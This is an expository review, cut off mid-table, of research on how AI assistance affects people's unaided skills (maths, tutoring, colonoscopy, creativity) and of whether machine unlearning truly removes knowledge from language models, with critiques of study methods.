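Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with American adults recruited online. In the first, people solved 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. A control group solved all 15 alone. The second experiment used fractions again, and the third used reading comprehension questions,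 five with the AI and three without. The table shows the results for the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: former AI users | Solved: control | Skipped: former AI users | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading, with pretest | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

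The large gap in the first experiment could be due entirely to which participants the researchers excluded. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Control participants had to solve those three alone, while the others could get the answers from the AI. As a result, the analysis left out 26 percent of the control group but only 3 percent of the AI group, and the control group probably lost many of its weakest members. If everyone excluded would have solved none of the final problems, which is an extreme assumption, both full groups would have averaged about 55 percent.

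The second experiment fixed this by having everyone first work on three easy problems alone and excluding people based on their results. The exclusion rates were then nearly equal, at 12 percent in the AI group and 13 percent in the control group. The control group also had a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, which disappeared before the final problems, so both groups experienced a similar interruption. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant (P = 0.019). Among people who had solved all three easy problems, it was 7 points.

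Some of this gap comes from people giving up. A skipped problem counted as unsolved, and former AI users skipped more often, although the difference in the second experiment could be due to chance. If they had solved all the extra problems they skipped, the gap would have narrowed by about half in each experiment. Participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, and they might have persisted longer if the result had mattered to them. Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder.

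The harm was concentrated among people who asked the AI for answers. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group reported using it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, so their choice may not have caused these differences. The 37 people who reported not using the AI at all solved 89 percent, 12 percentage points more than the control group, although both had worked unaided. AI help can't explain that gap, so the non-users must have differed in some other way, perhaps in motivation, that three easy problems did not reveal. Similar differences may explain part of the answer-seekers' low score.

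The final problems came immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues (2026) say they don't know whether the impairment would last for hours or days. It probably arose because the AI users had missed useful practice or had become less willing to make an effort. Ordinary forgetting is too slow to be the cause. At the 48-day half-life that Krakauer fitted for unused cognitive skills, a person would lose about 0.015 percent of a skill in 15 minutes.

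### Better practice without a better exam

Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they gave some high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students did 48 percent better than a control group during practice, but 17 percent worse in an exam without AI. A third group used a version of GPT-4 set up as a tutor, which supported students' own work and largely avoided the harm.

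Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2026 and reproduced the original estimates. The table shows these estimates as differences from the control group on a 0-to-1 scale, with the recalculated confidence intervals for the exam.

| Group | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI | 95% confidence interval for the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted GPT-4 | +0.137 | −0.054 | −0.124 to +0.015 |
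| GPT-4 as a tutor | +0.361 | −0.004 | −0.042 to +0.033 |

The intervals are wide because the experiment assigned whole classes to the groups. Students in the same class share a teacher, so precision depends more on the number of classes than on the number of students. There were only 44 classes, 13 of them with unrestricted GPT-4. Six of those 13 had teachers who taught no class in either of the other groups, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the teacher. The original method of calculating uncertainty works poorly with so few, unevenly distributed classes, and correcting for this raised the P value for the exam loss from 0.02 to 0.11. The estimated loss also shrinks from 0.054 to 0.020 if the analysis doesn't adjust for teachers.

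The experiment is much weaker evidence that unrestricted GPT-4 caused harm than its headline figure suggests. It still doesn't show that unrestricted GPT-4 was harmless, because the best estimate is a loss and the confidence interval includes one more than twice as large.

The tutor result is firmer. Students with the tutor did far better in practice, but even the top of the confidence interval for its effect on exam scores, 0.033, is less than a tenth of that gain. The exam came minutes after the practice and used matching problems, so students should have found it easy to apply anything they had learned. A school that judged the tutor by practice scores would have greatly overestimated its effect on what students could do alone.

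Missed learning also seems the best explanation for the results of an experiment with programmers by Shen and Tamkin (2026). According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), programmers randomly assigned access to AI mastered an unfamiliar programming library less well than those without it. Because the library was new to them, they had no existing mastery of it to lose.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* looks for the same effect over a longer period, using millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform during the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained from them. Because nobody assigned these students to use AI, the analysis relies on differences in how easily AI could do a problem and whether someone supervised the student. It therefore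 provides weaker evidence than an experiment would, but it covers ordinary study.

### Trials that find little or no harm

Practising with AI can also improve later unaided work. Lira and colleagues (2025) found this for writing, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report. In another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people completed a task with or without an AI assistant and then answered follow-up questions without it. Some of the benefit carried over. Participants with less education showed modest improvements, and neither education group showed signs of harm. The paper does not call this learning, because the follow-up came immediately and didn't require people to use the same skills on a new task.

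An experiment with logic puzzles shows why it helps to test people before they get the AI. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, asked 124 people to put six objects in order according to five rules. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to AI, then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request to the AI revealed the position of one object but reduced the score by either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point.

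In the last phase, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had previously had access to the cheaper AI took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had AI and 87 for people who had had the more expensive AI. All three groups had still improved since the first phase. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with the more expensive AI and 1.32 in the group with the cheaper AI. The cheaper-AI group therefore improved about two thirds as much as the group without AI, although the evidence for this difference is weak (P < 0.10, one-sided test).

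Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help. Once the analysis accounted for this, the number of requests made no detectable difference. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a similar pattern in the board games Connect Four and Othello. People who explained their thinking to an AI coach tended to play better afterwards without it, while those who just asked for the next move tended to play worse. The Othello study also included a group that never had the coach, and its later scores did not reliably differ from those of the coached group.

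In the fraction, puzzle and game studies, people who kept working on a problem themselves did better later. But people in all these studies chose whether to do so, and more capable or motivated people may ask for fewer answers. The school experiment comes closer to testing whether doing the work helps, because it assigned classes to unrestricted GPT-4 or to the tutor. The tutor's classes scored 0.050 higher on the exam, but after the correction for the small number of classes, that difference could also be due to chance (P = 0.14).

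### Learning an AI's mistakes

People can also learn false information from an AI and keep relying on it after the AI is withdrawn. Losing the AI doesn't explain this, because it wouldn't make people repeat the AI's particular mistakes.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Vicente and colleagues (2025) in which medical trainees classified cases, some of the trainees with advice from an AI. The AI was right about most cases but always wrong about one class. Later, all the trainees worked without the AI. Those who had received its advice misclassified 26 percent of the cases that the AI used to get wrong, compared with 1 percent for those who had trained without it. The bias also spread to new, evenly balanced cases, where former AI users chose the category that the AI's error favoured 76 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the others.

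Former AI users did slightly better on the remaining cases, with an error rate near zero compared with about 2 percent. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a single learned rule could produce all of these results. If the AI taught trainees to draw the line between two categories in the wrong place, they would do well on clear cases and badly on those near the line. A test with only clear cases would have suggested that training with the AI was harmless or even beneficial.

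Immediate feedback might help people notice such mistakes, but the evidence is ambiguous. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) compared medical students who received only AI advice with others who also learned, after each case, whether they and the AI had been right. In a later unaided phase, 30 cases depended on a diagnostic criterion that nobody had told the students about. The feedback group got 56 percent of these right, and the advice-only group got 48 percent. But the correct answer to all 30 was "positive", so students could also score higher by giving that answer more readily. On the other 40 cases, which had known criteria, the feedback group scored 74 percent and the advice-only group 78 percent. Across all 70 cases, the two groups were nearly equal.

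### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

A decline among experienced professionals would be harder to explain as missed learning. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors in Poland who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the doctors' four centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three months after.

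The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. This share fell from 28.4 percent of 795 unaided examinations to 22.4 percent of 648 (95 percent confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

No group of comparable doctors went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed to the decline in adenoma detection. The patients' median age dropped from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent. Adenomas are more common in older people and in men, so the first change would lower the detection rate and the second would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex still left a clear decline, but there may have been other, unrecorded differences. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report how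 long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which can strongly affect what they find. It is also unclear whether chance alone decided which patients had unaided examinations after the AI arrived. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but they were too rare for the study to rule out a modest decline.

If the decline is real, lack of practice probably didn't cause it. Nearly half of the analysed examinations from after the AI's introduction were done without it, so the doctors were still regularly searching for polyps themselves. They may instead have started searching differently. In an experiment Zhou describes, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI. A habit of waiting for the AI's markings could also inflate AI's measured benefit in trials whose control group consists of AI users.

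A later trial followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The table shows the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
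|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Neither group's detection rate after the AI was withdrawn differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends down to a detection rate of about 23 percent, so a loss of up to 5 percentage points is possible, but a loss as large as the 6 points in Poland fits the data poorly.

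The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret. They found more with AI, and in the raw figures they seemed to keep part of that gain afterwards, but the part they kept nearly vanished once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. These doctors also gained many months of experience during the trial, which might have hidden a loss caused by the AI. The trial had no group of trainees who never used AI, so we can't tell. Three of the seven also performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

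Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. When the Polish doctors performed their unaided examinations, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If doctors lose skill only while AI is part of their routine, and regain it soon after, that would produce both results. But there are other explanations. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Norwegian trial ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size, and doctors might have become worse only at finding small ones. Or something other than AI may have caused the decline in Poland.

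Other colonoscopy studies report no loss either, but they have similar weaknesses. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after the introduction of AI and found that their unaided detection rates didn't decline. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, although Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally, but it used past records from only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, October 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

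### Ideas that stay alike

In the ChatGPT experiment with 61 students, the quality of former users' ideas largely returned to normal, but the variety across users apparently didn't. On the seventh day, when nobody had ChatGPT, the former users' ideas were roughly as good as the control group's. Thirty days after the start, both groups listed uses for a sponge, again without ChatGPT. The two groups' lists were of similar quality, but the former users' lists resembled one another more than the control group's did.

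To measure this, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar different students' answers were. A score of 1 would mean the answers had the same meaning. The table gives the average scores for the task of listing unusual uses.

| Time | Control group | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, nobody has ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.35 |
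| Days 2 to 6, one group has it | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7, nobody has it | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, nobody has it | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Most of the gap in similarity between the groups disappeared when ChatGPT was withdrawn, falling from 0.13 to 0.03 on the first day without it. The gap was 0.06 on day 30, but a fading effect should not have doubled. The increase probably came from the choice of objects or from chance, since the control group's own average ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 on different days. A separate measure of how widely each group's ideas varied showed no difference between the groups on day 7, but less variety among former ChatGPT users on day 30. The evidence that similarity lasted for weeks therefore depends heavily on one short task about a sponge.

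Thirty-one students form 465 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each student belongs to 30 of them. A test that treats the pairs as independent makes the difference look more certain than it is. The former users may also have kept using ChatGPT on their own after the first week, in which case some of the similarity at day 30 would come from recent use.

The return to normal isn't entirely clear either. The paper states that no differences in quality remained, but its table of statistical tests shows that the former ChatGPT users' product ideas were more useful on day 7 (P = 0.021) and the uses they proposed were more novel on day 30 (P = 0.038). With 11 comparisons on those two days, chance could have produced both differences.

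If the lasting similarity is real, tests of individual ability would miss it, because each student could be as creative as before while the group produced a narrower range of ideas.

### Does the loss last, and does practice restore it?

Most of the experiments tested people within minutes of their using AI, so their results could reflect either a lasting loss or a brief lapse in effort. A four-week study gives slight evidence that some losses are brief. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI, then judged new items alone. The discussions raised accuracy by 21 percent. But by week 4, unaided accuracy on the new items at the end of a session was 15.3 percent lower than at the start of the study.

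The paper presents this as a decline in people's ability to detect misinformation, but their accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the AI, didn't change significantly. If they had lost the skill, they should have done worse then too. The results fit better with an effect within the session, such as tiredness or a tendency to wait for the AI's verdict. This explanation is also uncertain, because each unaided test had only four new items and no group went without AI for the whole month.

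Some effects may last longer. Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting losses in performance. Losses found within minutes may therefore not all be gone by the next day. But for students learning new material, a lower score weeks later may again mean that they learned less in the first place.

None of these studies randomly assigned former AI users to practise without it and then checked whether they caught up. The Norwegian trial comes closest, since its doctors performed more than 1,500 examinations after losing the AI. Their detection rate over those examinations was about the same as at the start of the trial. The researchers averaged over the whole phase and didn't track the first weeks separately, so the rate may have dropped and recovered, or it may never have dropped.

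Whether practice would help probably depends on what has changed. People who missed practice on fractions might catch up quickly by doing the same problems unaided afterwards. Those who had asked for answers still solved 65 percent of the final problems, which is far from the near-total loss that would prevent recovery in Battu's threshold model. A doctor who has begun to wait for an AI's markings may only need a few weeks of searching without them. But the medical trainees with the inherited bias were still applying the AI's rule when they practised without it in the unaided phase. More practice of that kind could make the mistake more habitual, so they would probably need to see the correct answers as well.

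## Does unlearning return a model to the state it would have had?

A language model that has trained on a document keeps what it learned even if the developer later deletes the document from its files. This matters when a person invokes the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law, when an author objects to the use of a copyrighted book, or when a model has learned information that could help someone make a weapon. The surest remedy is to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted data, but that is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Developers therefore turn to machine unlearning, which changes the existing model instead.

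The usual standard for success is retrain equivalence: the unlearned model should behave like one trained from scratch without the deleted data. In terms of exposure histories, the unlearned model has history AN and the retrained model has history NN, so retrain equivalence requires a residual effect of zero. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the distance between two models $u$ and $r$ as the average squared difference between their predictions on $m$ test inputs:

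$$d(u, r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert u(x_i) - r(x_i) \rVert^2$$

An unlearned model passes if its distance from the retrained model is no more than some small tolerance $\varepsilon$.

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on the examples to be forgotten, whereas ordinary training reduces error. It takes little compute because it needs only those examples. Yu and colleagues call methods that need no other data "local".

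### The same data in a different order

Local unlearning works the same way regardless of the order in which a model saw its training data. Yu and colleagues prove that, as a result, it cannot always achieve retrain equivalence for models trained in stages.

A model with a single weight $w$, which predicts $wx$ for an input $x$, shows why. Its squared error on an example to be forgotten is $(wx - y)^2$, and one step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ changes the weight to

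$$w + 2\eta x(wx - y).$$

Suppose a second model has a slightly different weight $v$, because it saw the same data in another order. If we apply the same step to both models and subtract, $y$ cancels out and the gap between the weights becomes

$$(1 + 2\eta x^2)(w - v).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the gap by the same factor, which is greater than 1.

The theorem extends this to linear regression with many weights, where two models train on two datasets in opposite orders and then unlearn the same examples. After enough steps, the distance between their predictions is at least

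$$C(1 + \rho)^{2t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $\rho$ is a positive number that depends on the step size and the forgotten data. $C$ is larger if the models already differed more in the directions that the forgotten data affect. With $\rho = 0.1$ and 50 steps, the growth factor is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. Since the distance is a squared difference, the predictions themselves are about 117 times further apart than at the start.

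Two models that are both within $\varepsilon$ of the retrained model can be at most $4\varepsilon$ from each other. If they are further apart, at least one of them is more than $\varepsilon$ from the retrained model. In the one-weight example with $\rho = 0.1$, a starting distance of 0.0001 and a tolerance of 0.01, the distance between the models exceeds $4\varepsilon$ after 32 steps.

Exponential growth has a limited effect in practice, because gradient ascent ruins a model if it goes on for long, and developers try to stop well before then. In the one-weight example, the error on the forgotten example also grows 117-fold in 50 steps. By that point the model's answers would be absurd, whereas a retrained model would only lack the forgotten information. Gradient ascent also amplifies differences unrelated to training order. The practical importance of order therefore depends on how much it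 affects the first few steps.

Yu and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned four copies of each model on four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three always came in that order, but the refusals came first, second, third or last. They then used the same procedure to unlearn the refusals in every copy. Without the refusal stage, the four copies of each model would have had identical training, so successful unlearning should make them all match the same retrained model.

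The table shows how far the average log probability of a refusal fell after one pass of gradient ascent through the refusal data. Higher numbers mean more forgetting.

| Refusals learned | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

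Every model forgot the refusals least when it had learned them last. In the largest Qwen model, the refusals even became slightly more likely. The researchers also tried two other local methods, and the copy that had learned the refusals last forgot them least in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method.

The side effects of unlearning also depended on order. In the two largest models, the change in grade-school math accuracy after unlearning varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders. For the largest Qwen model under gradient ascent, the range was 28 points. In two of the Llama models, copies that gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning still diverged afterward, so a developer could not have foreseen the difference by testing their answers beforehand.

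The order in which a model learns things can also determine whether unlearning one wording of an answer suppresses another. In a smaller experiment, a Llama model learned two wordings of the same unwanted answer, along with a refusal, in six different orders. After the model unlearned one wording, the other also became unlikely in two of the orders, but not in the remaining four.

These experiments show that a local method can't be relied on to match a retrained model, but they don't show how far off it typically is, because they compare unlearned models only with one another. The theorem doesn't cover methods that also use the retained data or that prepare for deletion during the original training. According to Yu and colleagues, an unlearning method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: using only the forgotten data, working without knowledge of the training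 history, and achieving retrain equivalence.

### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

An unlearned model might give the same answers as a model retrained without the deleted data and still have knowledge of that data in its weights. A relearning test checks for this by training the unlearned model further and measuring how quickly the knowledge comes back. Ebbinghaus's measure of savings similarly detects memory in people by how much faster they relearn something.

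Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually clean version of this test in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. Developers normally couldn't achieve unlearning this good, because this method requires a model that never saw the unwanted data. Yet when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened with multiplication and division in models trained on arithmetic.

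A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same English-only outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. All three models had behaved alike before the test, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what its earlier training had left in the weights.

Fast relearning is hard to interpret without a comparison model that never saw the data. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models but never trained them to predict the reply to a check, although the models could still read those replies as part of the game. One such model ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies in 64 percent of positions, compared with 68 percent for a fully trained model and 30 percent by chance. When they added the missing training, the models acquired the skill with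 less than 1 percent of the data that a model starting from scratch needed, or 3 to 8 percent counting the preceding warm-up steps.

These models had nothing to relearn, but they learned fast because they had already learned most of what they needed from the rest of chess. When Marosi and Antal taught the same models an equally difficult but arbitrary rule for replying to check, they needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data. A researcher who saw an unlearned model regain a skill quickly, and compared it only with a model starting from scratch, could mistake general competence for hidden knowledge of that skill.

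Slow relearning can mislead as well. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a relearning test on 11 unlearned versions of a Llama model. Two common methods left the model generally intact, and further training restored 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the deleted topics. Some other versions seemed to resist relearning only because unlearning had damaged the whole model. A version that unlearning has barely changed also regains little accuracy, because its accuracy hardly fell.

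To be compared fairly, methods also need to start from the same point. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares versions with nearly equal accuracy on the forgotten material, and finds that its modified method still relearns less than the original. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a retrained model for comparison, and finds that its new method resists relearning better than gradient ascent but not as well as retraining. Good results before a relearning test don't guarantee that the unlearning will last. The method in *BLADE* (2026) leaves almost no trace of the forgotten facts in the model's answers, but further training on those facts weakens the unlearning.

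### Forgotten names that come back

Deleted knowledge sometimes returns after training on data that don't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies in which a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters, and training on subjects such as chemistry reversed the unlearning of business questions. A model retrained without the deleted data could not recover the knowledge this way, because it would never have learned it.

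Researchers had mostly explained this by shared topics. Yoon and colleagues found that an influential comparison had used more training steps for some datasets than for others. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, training on meaningless filler text brought back about as much of the unlearned material as training on text about Harry Potter.

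They propose that similar sentence structure matters more than topic. To test this, they took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then trained it on one of two harmless datasets and asked it for the ten authors' full names. One dataset had other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and the other asked for different authors' full names in much the same words as the test. When the model had unlearned through 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors restored none of the names, even though the questions included them, while training on questions about different authors soon restored some.

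This is strong evidence that the names were still in the weights after unlearning. The names were invented and didn't appear in the dataset about other authors, so the model could hardly have guessed them or relearned them from it.

Yoon and colleagues also found that unlearning had mainly made the model worse at the stock phrases around each name, such as "The full name of the author is", and had affected the names themselves less. Training on similar sentences restored the phrases, and the names came back with them. When the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, the model lost phrases and names to a similar degree, and after 50 steps of unlearning the names no longer returned. The model also retained more information about the other authors. Training a model to refuse, which some developers use as a substitute for unlearning, was even easier to reverse.

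The evidence about sentence structure comes mostly from question-and-answer sets with very uniform wording. Deletion requests for ordinary web pages or books would involve more varied text, so sentence structure may explain less of what happens in those cases.

### Looking inside unlearned models

In very small networks, researchers can see where the knowledge stays. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise several logical patterns, each a combination of inputs that must all be on. They could read directly from the weights which patterns a network had learned. They erased one pattern, then retrained the network on that pattern, on all the patterns, or on only the others.

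They compared three methods of erasure. The first is gradient ascent. The second trains a copy of the network further on the unwanted pattern, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original network's weights. The third is distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to imitate the old one, here using only data without the unwanted pattern. The table gives the median number of training rounds before the network again recognised 80 percent of the cases it should.

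| Method of erasure | Trained on the erased pattern | Trained on all patterns | Trained on the others only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Subtracting a change | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

"Never" here means not within 60 rounds. After gradient ascent or subtraction, the weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before, so the pattern was still there, masked by a small adjustment. The distilled student's weights did not resemble the original ones.

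Kodama and colleagues also asked whether later training revealed the pattern through random drift or by reversing the erasure. They measured what fraction of the weights' movement lay along the line of the original erasure. For the subtraction method, the average was between 0.91 and 1.00 in every condition. A random movement of four weights would average about 0.42, so drift is a poor explanation. The patterns share neurons, and relearning the other patterns seems to pull the shared neurons back to their old settings. No one has yet shown that large language models recover in the same way.

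Measurements inside larger models support the same conclusion, though less directly. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each neuron pushed a model towards or away from facts about celebrities that it had unlearned. Most unlearning methods had barely weakened the neurons that supported the right answers, and had mainly strengthened neurons that opposed those answers.

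Yang and colleagues got mixed results from retraining. A Qwen model answered 0 percent of the forgotten questions correctly after gradient ascent, and 64 percent after further training on harmless instructions. A Llama model treated the same way reached only 17 percent. They appear to treat 33 percent as the accuracy of random guessing, so the Llama result may not show any recovery.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of three versions of a model: before it learned facts about invented authors, after it learned them, and after it unlearned a few. Unlearning moved the model's activity away from its state after learning but did not return it to its state before learning. It mostly altered the later layers, where the model turns what it has retrieved into words, and left the early and middle layers largely unchanged.

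Adjusting this activity while the model answered, without any retraining, recovered about 50 percent of the lost knowledge in a Qwen model and 90 percent in a Gemma model. These figures are closer to a maximum than to a typical recovery, because the researchers tuned the strength of the adjustment on the forgotten facts themselves. Random adjustments recovered much less. The main experiments trained the model to answer that it didn't know, which would be expected to hide knowledge rather than remove it, but unlearning with gradient ascent gave similar results.

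Unlearning facts in one language often fails to remove them in another. A Qwen model that had learned facts about authors in Turkish scored 99 out of 100 on Turkish questions about the authors it was later meant to forget. Unlearning in Turkish lowered the score by 95 points, but unlearning the same facts in English lowered it by only 55, and in Russian by 16. A company that handled a deletion request by unlearning in only one language could leave most of the information available in another.

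### Guarantees and fresh copies

Certified unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee. A common form compares the model that unlearning might produce with the model that retraining might produce, both of which vary because training involves chance. For any set of possible models $S$, the guarantee requires

$$P(\text{unlearned} \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(\text{retrained} \in S) + \delta,$$

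and the same with the two models exchanged. Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers that set how strict the guarantee is. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, no property of the model is more than about 11 percent likelier after unlearning than after retraining. This covers the weights as well as the answers, so it also limits what a relearning test could reveal.

These methods avoid the impossibility theorem because they use more than the forgotten data. Yu and colleagues explain that some, including methods published in 2025, need access to the retained data or similar data, while others require the developer to have trained the model in a certain way. For example, a developer can train separate models on separate portions of the data, combine their predictions, and retrain only the model whose portion contained a deleted item. This removes the item's influence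 exactly, but it doesn't help with a large model already trained in the ordinary way.

Distillation does well in relearning tests, although it offers no such guarantee. Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then trained a student with random initial weights to imitate it. The student copied the model's behaviour but relearned the deleted skill much more slowly than the unlearned model, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the initial unlearning was poor. In arithmetic, one unlearning method left the model with 62 percent accuracy on the skills it should keep, compared with 80 percent for the best method, and the student trained to imitate that model was less resistant to relearning.

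Training a student from scratch costs a lot of computing power, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them through distillation. They shrank each weight and added random noise:

$$w_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,w_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). More damage made relearning slower but repair more expensive. At its strongest, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the computing power, and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data. Most of the saving is therefore in labelling. A developer who can't afford to retrain a large model for each deletion request probably can't afford this either.

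### Leaving the data out from the start

A developer who knows in advance what a model should not learn can filter the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters trained after documents related to biological threats were removed. Under the stricter filter, these documents made up 8 to 9 percent of the training data. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation required, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of related text. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid a safeguard added to an unfiltered model after training, but had no such effect on the filtered models. The researchers note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information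 if someone supplies it in the prompt.

Filtering doesn't always beat unlearning by much. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they retrained their largest models on medical text, the model trained without individual medical words and phrases needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to catch up with an unfiltered one. The model trained without whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. Removing whole documents misses medical passages in texts about other things, so that model had already learned some medicine.

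Another approach is to let the model see the unwanted data but control where it stores what it learns. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some of a model's weights for biology, allowed text labelled as biology to change only those weights, and set them to zero after training. This ablation works because the training was designed for it. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology to match an ordinary model, compared with 85 to 92 million after filtering and 13 million after conventional unlearning. The method also worked better than filtering when some biology text was mislabelled, though general training took about 6 percent more computing power.

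In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the ordinary pretraining data, and after every 50 training steps they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. For models with about a billion parameters, the table shows how much medical text each then needed to catch up with an unfiltered model.

| Training | Tokens needed (millions) | Relative to filtering |
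|---|---|---|
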